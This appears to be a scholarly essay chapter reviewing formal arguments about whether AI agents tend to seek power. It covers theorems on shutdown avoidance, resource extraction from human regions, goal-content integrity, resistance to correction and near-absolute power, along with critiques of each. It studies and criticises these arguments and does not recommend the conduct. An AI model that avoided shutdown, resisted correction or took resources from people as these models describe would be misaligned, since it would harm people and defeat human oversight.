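Turner and Tadepalli give a simpler illustration, based on the video game Pac-Man, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a game can end in only three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The agent assigns these endings the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

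| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six orders. Survival is best in the other four because it leads to two of the three endings. Now suppose a larger world has 100 final states, all equally easy to reach, and shutdown is one of them. If their rewards are random and independent, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for about 1 in 100 reward functions.

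### The theorems and their conditions

Turner and colleagues' main results extend this reasoning to environments where the agent may keep moving. They all require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one.

| Subject | Condition | Conclusion for most reward functions |
|---|---|---|
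| Power of two states | The options from one state contain a copy of all the worthwhile options from the other | The state with more options has at least as much power, at any discount rate |
| Choice between two actions | The options after one action contain a copy of those after the other, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these actions | The action that leaves more options is optimal at least as often, at any discount rate |
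| Where the agent ends up | The agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, and one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, with no overlap between these patterns and other worthwhile ones | The agent ends up in the larger set at least as often |
| Staying in one particular state forever | The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and there is at least one other state where it could stay forever | Ending up elsewhere is optimal at least as often, and strictly more often if there are two or more such alternatives |

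The results that hold for every discount rate apply only when the two sets of options match very closely, and Turner and colleagues concede that few environments meet this condition. The long-run results apply to many more environments, but only for an agent that doesn't discount future rewards at all.

Shutdown avoidance follows from the last row. A robot can idle in the middle of a room and then leave, but it can't leave shutdown. If its best policy ends somewhere else, that policy must avoid shutdown altogether. In the full game of Pac-Man, stepping into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

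The usefulness of power does not follow from its definition, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In one small environment with random rewards, going north leads to a state with power 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The northern state gives access to everything the other state does, plus one more option, but for most reward functions going there is a detour.

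The theorems also imply little about choices that are easy to undo. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' power differs by at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore gains almost no power by taking something now that it could just as easily take later, whereas an irreversible choice can affect its power much more.

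Keeping options open can be harmless or even helpful. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would rule out some future states.

They conjectured that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around, but the theorems don't cover this. They acknowledged that they had no formal account of whether, when or why power-seeking would disempower others. Thorstad objects that an agent with more power in their sense might use it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

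In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) went further than the earlier paper, writing that because most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent would very probably resist correction. That conclusion needs a premise about which goals real agents have, and the theorems don't supply one.

### Adding resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modelled resources directly. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Some actions yield new resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region's final state, and it may care a great deal about some regions and not at all about others.

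Suppose the agent doesn't care about the region where people live. Let $u$ be the highest utility it can get elsewhere without using anything from that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if extraction yields at least as many resources as it uses and the extracted resources let the agent get more than $u$ elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, but what happens there can change its utility by at most $\Delta u$, the result still holds when the extracted resources let it get more than $u+\Delta u$ elsewhere.

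They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of $m$ bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region and the others contain at least $m$ zeros, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it cares about the region, it turns nearly all the bits there into 1s or burns them. In both cases it ignores any preferences inhabitants might have about how their bits should look.

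In this model, an additional energy source is still worth something to an agent that has others. The model therefore counts against the view that a powerful AI system would leave Earth alone because space has so much more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, which an indifferent agent would take if doing so required few enough resources. They expect such an agent to trade with people only while trade yields more than force.

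This argument doesn't depend on random goals, so it is harder to dismiss than one that counts how many shuffled versions of a goal favour having more options. But it applies only if the extra resources would help with the agent's particular goal, which they wouldn't if the agent could already get everything it wants from its own regions. Retaliation matters too, because extraction isn't worthwhile if the agent would lose more in the resulting fight than it would gain. And the agent in the model always finds the best strategy, which no real system can do.

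### Agents that make mistakes

Turner and colleagues also assumed perfect decisions. They noticed that, under this assumption, a person who can buy any lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket, though nobody would normally say so. Turner and Tadepalli later replaced the assumption with a property they call retargetability. It means roughly that changing an agent's settings, such as its utility function or the reward that engineers use in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

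Suppose that each setting under which the agent chooses death can be shuffled into $n$ different settings under which it survives, and that no two death settings share any of these. Then survival settings outnumber death settings by at least $n$ to 1. In the three-ending game $n$ is 2, and with 100 final states it is 99.

Turner and Tadepalli applied this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. Leaving the first room makes far more final screens possible, so an agent that picks the best final screen will leave the room under most reward functions. An older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave, whatever the reward, so changing the reward can't retarget it. They argue that a better explorer, such as Go-Explore, is probably retargetable. They speculate that as training methods improve, more reward functions will produce power-seeking agents.

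The theorem covers so many kinds of agent that it reveals little about their motives. A program that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random will avoid the ghost two-thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli count this program as retargetable, although it has no goal.

The result also depends on what one shuffles. If only one of the five actions in Montezuma's Revenge keeps the player alive, an agent that cares about which button it presses will die under most shuffles, because the other four are fatal. But an agent that cares about the final screen will survive under most shuffles, because staying alive lets it reach more of them.

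### Goals that fit the training

Engineers don't choose a model's goals at random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only "training-compatible" goals, meaning reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were training-compatible. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

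Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They shuffle the rewards only among states the agent never visited in training, so the shuffled goals still fit everything it did there. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown, which in their model the agent collects just once. Let $r$ be the reward for some other state to which it can keep returning, and let $V$ be the expected number of visits after discounting. If shutdown is optimal, then

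$$r_{\text{off}}\ge V\,r$$

For a patient enough agent, $V$ is greater than 1. Swapping the two rewards then makes returning to the other state worth $V\,r_{\text{off}}$ and shutdown worth $r$, so the agent avoids shutdown. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. At $\gamma=0.9$, a state counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and stay there indefinitely.

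This is the best formal reply to the complaint that random goals ignore training, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal, and that goal must be drawn at random from those compatible with its training. Rewards can't be negative, which rules out futures so bad that the agent would prefer to be shut down. The agent must also be unable to reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. Finally, it collects the shutdown reward only once, which puts shutdown at a disadvantage that it didn't have in Turner and colleagues' model.

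CoinRun is a reason to doubt the random pick. The agent learned to run to the end of the level, a simple rule that carried over from training, rather than an arbitrary pattern of rewards for unfamiliar screens. An agent with a simple rule might still avoid shutdown, but one would have to examine the rule to find out.

### Dreamland

Thorstad describes a case where counting states gives an absurd result. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and does nothing except, say, count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the two rooms. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

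In the example with 100 final states and random rewards, shutdown is the best state 1% of the time. If a Dreamland of 901 states replaces shutdown and the other 99 states remain, the best of the 1,000 states is in Dreamland about 90% of the time. Yet for the rest of the world, an agent that counts sheep in Dreamland forever is hardly different from one that is switched off.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers have an easy way to make those agents harmless. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but thinks it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

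The best response is to accept that dream states are alike and to count only outcomes that differ in ways that matter to the agent, then compare how many of them each choice leaves open. A robot that wants coffee doesn't care which dream state it is in, so for that robot Dreamland is one outcome, just as shutdown is. A version of the argument still holds, since a coffee robot does better outside Dreamland. But this count requires knowing something about the goal, so the number of states in the model isn't enough on its own to show whether most goals favour having more options.

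### Goals built from features

Turner himself came to doubt that realistic goals can be shuffled freely. Pac-Man's designers gave points for eating dots, and someone training a football program would give points for touchdowns. Such rewards depend on a few features of the situation. Shuffling the scores of all possible Pac-Man screens would usually give one screen a large reward and an almost identical one nothing, a rule that no designer would write.

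He worked out the effect of shuffling only the feature weights. In one small grid, the reward depends on whether the agent stands on a triangle, a circle or a star. Going left leads only to triangles, while going right leaves the circle and the star available. At least two-thirds of the shuffles favour going right. Counting individual squares had guaranteed only half, so in this case more realistic goals strengthen the tendency.

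In another grid, the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left makes both negative, and going right makes both positive. An agent with positive weights on both goes right, and one with negative weights on both goes left. Shuffling the weights can't turn one case into the other, so the theorems predict nothing here.

Turner also considered a program playing the strategy game StarCraft whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a capable learner gathers that resource and needs to stay alive to do so. If all the weights are negative, it gets rid of its resources. The signs of the weights are enough to predict this behaviour, without counting how many possible goals favour each option.

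The tendency disappears if goals can depend on the complete record of the agent's own actions, because as many of those goals favour dying as favour surviving. Turner nevertheless thought that the ways people specify objectives are flexible enough for his results to hold in the cases that matter. His view is plausible for goals such as making money, which concern the state of the world and leave the agent many ways to do better, but it remains a judgement about which goals people will specify.

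### Would training produce the shuffled goals?

Thorstad's more general objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, however it would act if they were shuffled. Suppose it values shutdown at 3, the lower and upper states of the left-hand room at 2 each, and those of the right-hand room at 1 each. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of these values would favour something else. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise argues that Turner and Tadepalli's broader theorem describes tendencies across the space of goals and establishes nothing about any fixed agent.

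Shuffles might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with a different arrangement, but Thorstad doubts that too. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make that person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they only narrowly avoided becoming one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers put a crime at the top, but the longer list of crimes doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

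Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They presented the count as a guide for someone who has no other information about the reward function, and noted that designers usually try to specify a good one. They also warned that some shuffles may be more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem considers only goals that fit the training, but it still assumes that one of them is picked at random.

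Thorstad's comparison also relies on the disputed assumption that training produces decent AI systems as reliably as upbringing and human nature produce decent adults. We can trust that most people won't become robbers because we know how reliable upbringing and human nature are, but whether training works as well is an open question. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But the system could understand this and still not care, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows.

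A goal can also be dangerous without resembling a random shuffle of human values. Russell's robot has an ordinary goal with something left out. The strongest argument for expecting AI systems to avoid shutdown is therefore based on the goals that training is likely to produce and what would help achieve each one. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't provide this kind of argument.

### Is reward what the agent wants?

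Turner's most basic doubt is about the link between reward and goals. His 2021 theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, but he came to think it was a mistake to treat that function as what a trained agent wants. Turner and Tadepalli admit in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely to mean a trained agent's goals.

In the training methods Turner had in mind, reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded behaviour. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot never thinks about the button, training can't strengthen such thoughts, and the robot could end up caring about clean floors and not about reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their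 genes without making that our main aim.

He has since qualified the argument as it applies to language models. They learn from huge amounts of text before anyone trains them with rewards, so they may already be able to think about reward when that training begins. The training could then strengthen such thoughts.

Turner also regrets basing so much of his work on optimal policies. Another researcher had told him that the optimal policy in a realistic environment would be impossibly complex, so studying it would reveal little about real systems. Turner disagreed at the time, and later called his disagreement a serious error. His work with Tadepalli partly addresses this problem because it covers agents that learn from experience and make mistakes.

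The theorems are about numbers attached to states, so they apply equally well if those numbers represent the agent's final goal rather than its reward, provided that the agent plans to achieve that goal. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan in this way. But it is even harder to know which distribution of goals to use, because nobody chooses a learned goal directly, the way engineers choose a reward function.

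Turner's own account of the cleaning robot includes an instrumental reason. In his account, a robot that has learned to care about clean floors doesn't take over the reward button, even once it understands what the button does. Pressing the button, he argues, would train the robot to care about pressing it, and the floors would then stay dirty. The robot leaves the button alone to protect its current goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

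## Can power be measured without knowing what it is for?

Turner's measure averages over many possible goals, so its values depend on which goals are included. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that the seemingly simpler definition of power, as the ability to get what you want, would make power useful by definition. An ability to pursue your ends effectively is worth having if you give up nothing for it, but so are birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena. This kind of usefulness gives no reason to expect superintelligent machines to seek any of the three.

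On that definition, what counts as power also varies with the goal, so someone who doesn't know a machine's goal can't say what would count as power for it. Gallow adds that they would have no reason to assume its power must reduce humanity's. Thorstad makes a similar point when he says that an agent with power in Turner's sense might use it to save the whales.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate three things people mean by power:

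- Resource control is command of things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The President of the United States has a great deal of it.
- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve your own goal even if plans go wrong, like a traveller who has the fare for a taxi in case the bus breaks down.
- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many of the goals that an observer thinks you might have.

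Most agents with a distant goal have reason to want goal-robust power, but people who worry about AI mainly worry about resource control, which is not always the same thing. Levinstein and Rushing expect that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would avoid becoming president because the job would interfere with playing professional baseball or staying out of the news.

To predict how a machine with unknown goals will behave, one needs something like a goal-agnostic measure of power. Levinstein and Rushing point out that such a measure depends on the observer's guesses about the goals. The difficulty is finding one that needs as few guesses as possible.

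### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney defines power without referring to the agent's goals. In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent can usually choose among several plans, and each plan leads to a lottery. An agent's power, on this definition, is the set of lotteries it can bring about, so an agent has more power when this set is larger.

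To find out whether agents would seek power in this sense, he imagines a "random agent" that maximises expected utility and has random goals. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of goals is, that any pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost surely cares about something. The agent chooses between two positions and picks at random if they are equally good.

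Tarsney examines four ways in which one set of lotteries can be larger than another. Inclusion means the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and something more. Interiority means the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. The other two, permuted inclusion and permuted interiority, apply the same tests after relabelling the outcomes.

Suppose a traveller will end up in Lisbon, Prague or Oslo, and has to choose between two travel agencies.

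| Way of being larger | Agency with the smaller set | Agency with the larger set | What a random traveller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Lisbon | Lisbon or Prague | Leans towards the larger set |
| Interiority | An equal chance of each city | The same, but the traveller may move up to 5 percentage points from any city to any other | Almost surely chooses the larger set |
| Permuted inclusion | Lisbon 1/2, Prague 1/3, Oslo 1/6 | Either Lisbon 1/3, Prague 1/2, Oslo 1/6, or Lisbon 1/6, Prague 2/3, Oslo 1/6 | Never leans towards the smaller set, but may not lean either way |
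| Permuted interiority | Lisbon 80%, Prague 10%, Oslo 10% | Prague 80%, Lisbon 10%, Oslo 10%, with the same freedom to move 5 points | Leans towards the larger set |

Suppose one travel agency sells flights only to Lisbon, and another sells flights to both Lisbon and Prague. A traveller who prefers Prague chooses the second agency, and one who prefers Lisbon tosses a coin because both agencies sell that flight. If ties between cities are too rare to matter, a random traveller picks the agency with more destinations 75% of the time.

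With interiority, anyone who isn't indifferent among all three cities can move 5 points from the city they like least to the one they like most. So they do better with the larger set, whatever their tastes.

The permuted inclusion case is Tarsney's, with cities added. Swapping the labels "Lisbon" and "Prague" turns the smaller agency's only offer into one of the larger agency's two, so by this test the larger agency gives more power. But every offer carries a 1/6 chance of Oslo, so only a traveller's preference between Lisbon and Prague matters. Those who prefer Lisbon go to the smaller agency, those who prefer Prague go to the larger one, and random travellers split evenly between the two.

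With permuted interiority, the tendency to choose the larger set can be very slight. A traveller who loves Lisbon will turn down a trip that probably ends in Prague, however finely it can be adjusted. If the utilities of the three cities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, random travellers choose the larger set about 52% of the time.

### Survival, information and money

Several of Bostrom's instrumental goals fit this account. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so it has every lottery the destroyed agent has and usually many more. He admits that this is a slight idealisation. It fails, for example, for a robot that wants to be switched off, because an idle robot is still on.

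Information works in a similar way, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, with a 60% chance that it is in the left one. Without looking, an agent can choose any chance of getting the prize from 40% to 60%. If it can look first, it can choose any chance from 0% to 100%. Looking helps an agent that wants to avoid the prize as much as one that wants to get it.

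Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power. If these resources make an agent better at pursuing every goal, they increase its power in the sense of interiority, and every random agent will almost surely want them. But few resources are that versatile. Levinstein and Rushing observe that money isn't especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk.

These results go some way towards answering Gallow. They don't define power by reference to what the agent wants, and they imply something about what agents will pay for it. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.6 to it, a position with more power is worth 0.7, and an attempt to reach the better position has a probability $p$ of ending in an outcome worth 0. The agent will make the attempt if

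$$0.7(1-p)>0.6$$

which holds for any risk below about 14%. When one position is better in the sense of interiority, every agent that cares about anything will accept some risk to reach it, though for some agents the acceptable risk may be tiny.

Gallow's candles are still a problem for inclusion, because a free box of candles adds some lotteries and takes none away, so it counts as power. Interiority distinguishes money from candles better, because candles don't help with most of the things an agent might want to change. But interiority is very demanding. Tarsney concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank the options a real agent faces. Becoming president, for instance, opens up a great many possibilities but closes off a career in baseball.

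Real agents also need time and effort to choose. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to read, so it can be rational to prefer a short list compiled by someone else. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment. Tarsney's agents choose instantly and without effort, and the model would have to include any resentment in the outcomes.

### Ten outcomes and two kinds of power

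Since most pairs of positions involve trade-offs, a number for the power each position gives would be useful. Such a number would rank every pair of positions, but Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair can guarantee even that random agents never lean towards the lower-ranked position.

His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option, which I'll call removing, lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a chance of 1/9 each. The other option, boosting, lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The chosen outcome then has a chance of 3/12, and the rest have 1/12 each. Neither option favours any outcome in advance.

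| Agent | Expected utility of removing | Expected utility of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one (nine worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Wants only one outcome (one worth 1, nine worth 0) | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

Removing gives more useful power to the easy-to-please agent, which wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes. The hard-to-please agent is better off boosting, because it wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power in any sense that predicts its choice.

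One can work out exactly where the preference changes. Set the agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, and let $T$ be the total utility of the other eight. Removing the worst outcome is worth $(1+T)/9$, and boosting the best one is worth $(3+T)/12$. Boosting is better when

$$\frac{3+T}{12}>\frac{1+T}{9},\qquad\text{that is, when } T<5$$

So an agent prefers boosting if it values those eight middling outcomes at less than 0.625 on average. If the utilities of all ten outcomes are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 89% of random agents prefer boosting.

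That percentage comes from the assumption about how utilities are spread. Tarsney's definition of random goals deliberately leaves the spread open, so not knowing an agent's goals, in his sense, includes not knowing how demanding the agent is. The definition allows distributions in which nearly all agents are hard to please, as well as ones in which nearly all are easy to please and therefore prefer removing.

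He considers one natural candidate for a complete measure: the highest probability the agent could give an event, meaning any set of outcomes, averaged over all events. The average is about 0.56 for removing and 0.58 for boosting, so boosting gives slightly more power by this measure. An agent that is easy to please would still choose to remove.

### Empowerment

Researchers in information theory have a different number, called empowerment, which also leaves out goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the question of whether it's better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later perceives:

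$$\mathfrak E=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S$ is what it perceives afterwards, and $I(A;S)$ is the average amount of information, in bits, that $S$ carries about $A$. Empowerment is the highest value of $I(A;S)$ that any way of choosing actions, $p(a)$, could produce. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach, so eight results give 3 bits. An agent that can't affect anything it perceives has 0 bits, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

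With ten outcomes, empowerment ranks removing an outcome above boosting one, the reverse of the ranking given by Tarsney's average over events. When the agent removes an outcome, an observer who sees which outcome occurs learns only that the agent didn't remove that one. This cuts the agent's possible choices from ten to nine, which gives $\log_2(10/9)$, or about 0.15 bits. Boosting gives about 0.13 bits. Two reasonable measures that ignore goals therefore disagree about which option gives more power, and neither can be used to predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose.

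Empowerment can also reward useless influence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person who has one of four possible goals and can make three moves. A robot decides what those moves will affect.

The robot can connect the person to a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each of three moves, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which allows $8^3=512$ histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the board and let the person achieve whichever goal they have. This allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, because the person can achieve one of four goals at any of the three moves, or none at all. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore give them the useless switches.

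This resembles the problem with Thorstad's Dreamland, which looked attractive because it had many nearly identical states. Economists who measure freedom by counting options have the same problem, because a choice between a red car and a blue one counts as much as a choice between a car and a train.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list. The useless switches score nothing on that measure, but someone has to write the list. Even when the list included every outcome in the simulated environments, the two measures often ranked situations differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

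### Near-absolute power

The difficulty of comparing different kinds of power disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can also produce any lottery over outcomes, so no other position could be better for it, whatever it wants. In the example with ten outcomes, absolute power is worth 1 to both the easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please one. Small changes in what an agent can do change its expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

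Agents will still differ in how much they would risk for absolute power. Suppose a failed attempt to gain it leads to the agent's worst outcome. The agent that wants only one outcome can get 0.25 by boosting, so it will make the attempt whenever the chance of success is above one in four. The agent that is content with nine outcomes can already get 1 by removing the tenth, so it has nothing to gain from absolute power and won't take any risk for it.

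Tarsney makes an exception for agents like this, whose prospects are already very good, and for cases where seeking power requires large sacrifices. He thinks instrumental convergence will be a better guide to the behaviour of future AI systems if they have a realistic chance of near-absolute power. It may be a poor guide if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have no such chance and often give up a quiet private life for the power they have.

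So the argument is strongest for the systems that people fear most. But it assumes that those systems could succeed, and we can't establish that by explaining what power is.

### At whose expense?

Several agents can have absolute power at once, even though the term suggests domination. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested different toppings, the others would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any order with certainty.

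The friends have this power because they defer to each other. Their shared taste alone isn't enough. If they all wanted mushrooms but would refuse to eat anchovies, they would all get the pizza they wanted, but nobody would have absolute power, because nobody could be sure of getting an anchovy pizza.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. One agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. A machine with near-absolute power over matters people disagree about would have to be able to overrule them, unless they had already decided to let it have its way. This is the most direct way that power in the broad sense leads to power over others, and it depends on both what the machine wants and how other people would respond.

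Game theory offers a more precise version for two extreme cases. Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended Turner's measure to several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A later post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a proof that power is scarce in constant-sum games. In these games the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, as in chess, so one player can gain only if another loses. For common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same payoff, the project had a partial result suggesting that power isn't scarce in the same way. Most dealings between people fall between these extremes, and those between people and machines probably would too.

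One agent's gain in power can also reduce another's because they need the same space or equipment, even if neither objects to the other's goal. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simple grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. The assistant's training took no account of the bystander, and moving a box out of the user's way may block the bystander.

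Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's influence with a variant of empowerment and compared it with the bystander's influence under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Giving the assistant a different objective in the same worlds changed this rate dramatically, so the layout alone didn't determine it. More capable assistants didn't always take more influence away from the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help its user while doing less accidental harm to others.

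## If power would help, will the agent seek it?

A billion dollars would help most people get more of what they want, yet few people try to earn it. Gallow gives himself as an example. The money might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to seek it, because he doesn't value it more than the time it would take to get, even ignoring the chance of failure.

The example separates the two claims that run together in Bostrom's thesis: that power would be valuable to have, and that it would be rational to pursue. Suppose that success would be worth $V$ to the agent, that an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempt uses up something worth $C$ to the agent whether or not it succeeds. Then the attempt is rational only if

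$$pV > C$$

Showing that $V$ is large for nearly every goal does not determine $p$ or $C$. Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" hides this gap. People argue that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain resources, which may mean only that it would benefit from them, and then conclude that it will probably try to get them.

Seeking power sometimes defeats the agent's goal. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to develop better technology or accumulate money would delay the milk.

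### One-off choices

Gallow tests the second claim. He assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, would have desires, and that we should treat these desires as random unless someone designs them carefully. A "world" is a complete way things might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number for how much she likes it. Gallow assumes that these numbers have the same average for every world, that each is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as the same distance below it, and that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

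Given these assumptions, he proves that if Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if she performs act $A$, and let $D(W)$ be how much she wants that world. The difference between the expected utilities of acts $A$ and $B$ is

$$EU(A)-EU(B)=\sum_W\left[P_A(W)-P_B(W)\right]D(W)$$

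Every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that was above the average is the same distance below it, and vice versa. Switching to the mirror image changes the sign of the whole sum, so an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer $A$ as $B$. If such an agent is choosing between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, with nothing further to decide, the two choices are equally likely.

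This is less damaging to Bostrom than it sounds, because people want power mostly for what they can do with it later, and a one-off choice is followed by no later choices. Gallow therefore then considers sequences of choices, and he finds three ways in which even random desires make some choices more likely than others.

### Three leanings

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this for choices among three or more acts, with the extra assumption that her desires follow a bell curve. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome, and two others each lead to a coin toss between two outcomes of their own. A coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, and averages are less often extreme than single numbers. The certain outcome is therefore the best of the three about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for each coin toss, and it is also more likely than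 either coin toss to be the worst.

Gallow sees no reason why a tendency to leave less to chance should favour the goals on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose, so improving her own mind may leave more to chance. A new and disruptive agent might also make the future less predictable by staying alive. A world without people could be easier to predict, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded.

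She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose $a$. If she cares only about the prize, changing her desires makes no difference when she already prefers $a$, but leaves her with the wrong prize when she prefers $b$. If she settles ties with a coin toss, she keeps her desires three times in four. If she might also care about the change itself, there are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and takes $a$, keeps them and takes $b$, or changes them and takes $a$. When each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

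There are exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to press a button that happens to change its goals. But Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change what she wants. He doubts this makes her likely to attack them, since people could be useful to her in other ways.

The third leaning is towards having more choices later. Gallow imagines a game with a different prize each day. Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, there is a one in five chance that the first is her favourite, so there is a four in five chance that waiting on day one is best. The five complete plans, such as "take the first prize" and "wait for the third", are still equally likely to suit her, but four of them begin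 with waiting.

Waiting has no penalty in this version. Suppose instead that each prize's value to the agent is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and that each day of waiting subtracts 0.1. Waiting on day one is then best about 58% of the time. If each day subtracts 0.2, waiting is best 41% of the time, so most agents take the first prize. All the agents would still like to have the other four prizes to choose from, but most would lose more by waiting than they would gain from the choice.

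### Russian roulette

Gallow uses a counterexample to argue that an agent can lean towards having more choices without leaning towards survival, even though death would leave it none. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. If she is equally likely to favour any of these plans, she will very probably pull the trigger. Even if the game allows at most two rounds and her desires are drawn from a bell curve, the safe option is best only about 36% of the time.

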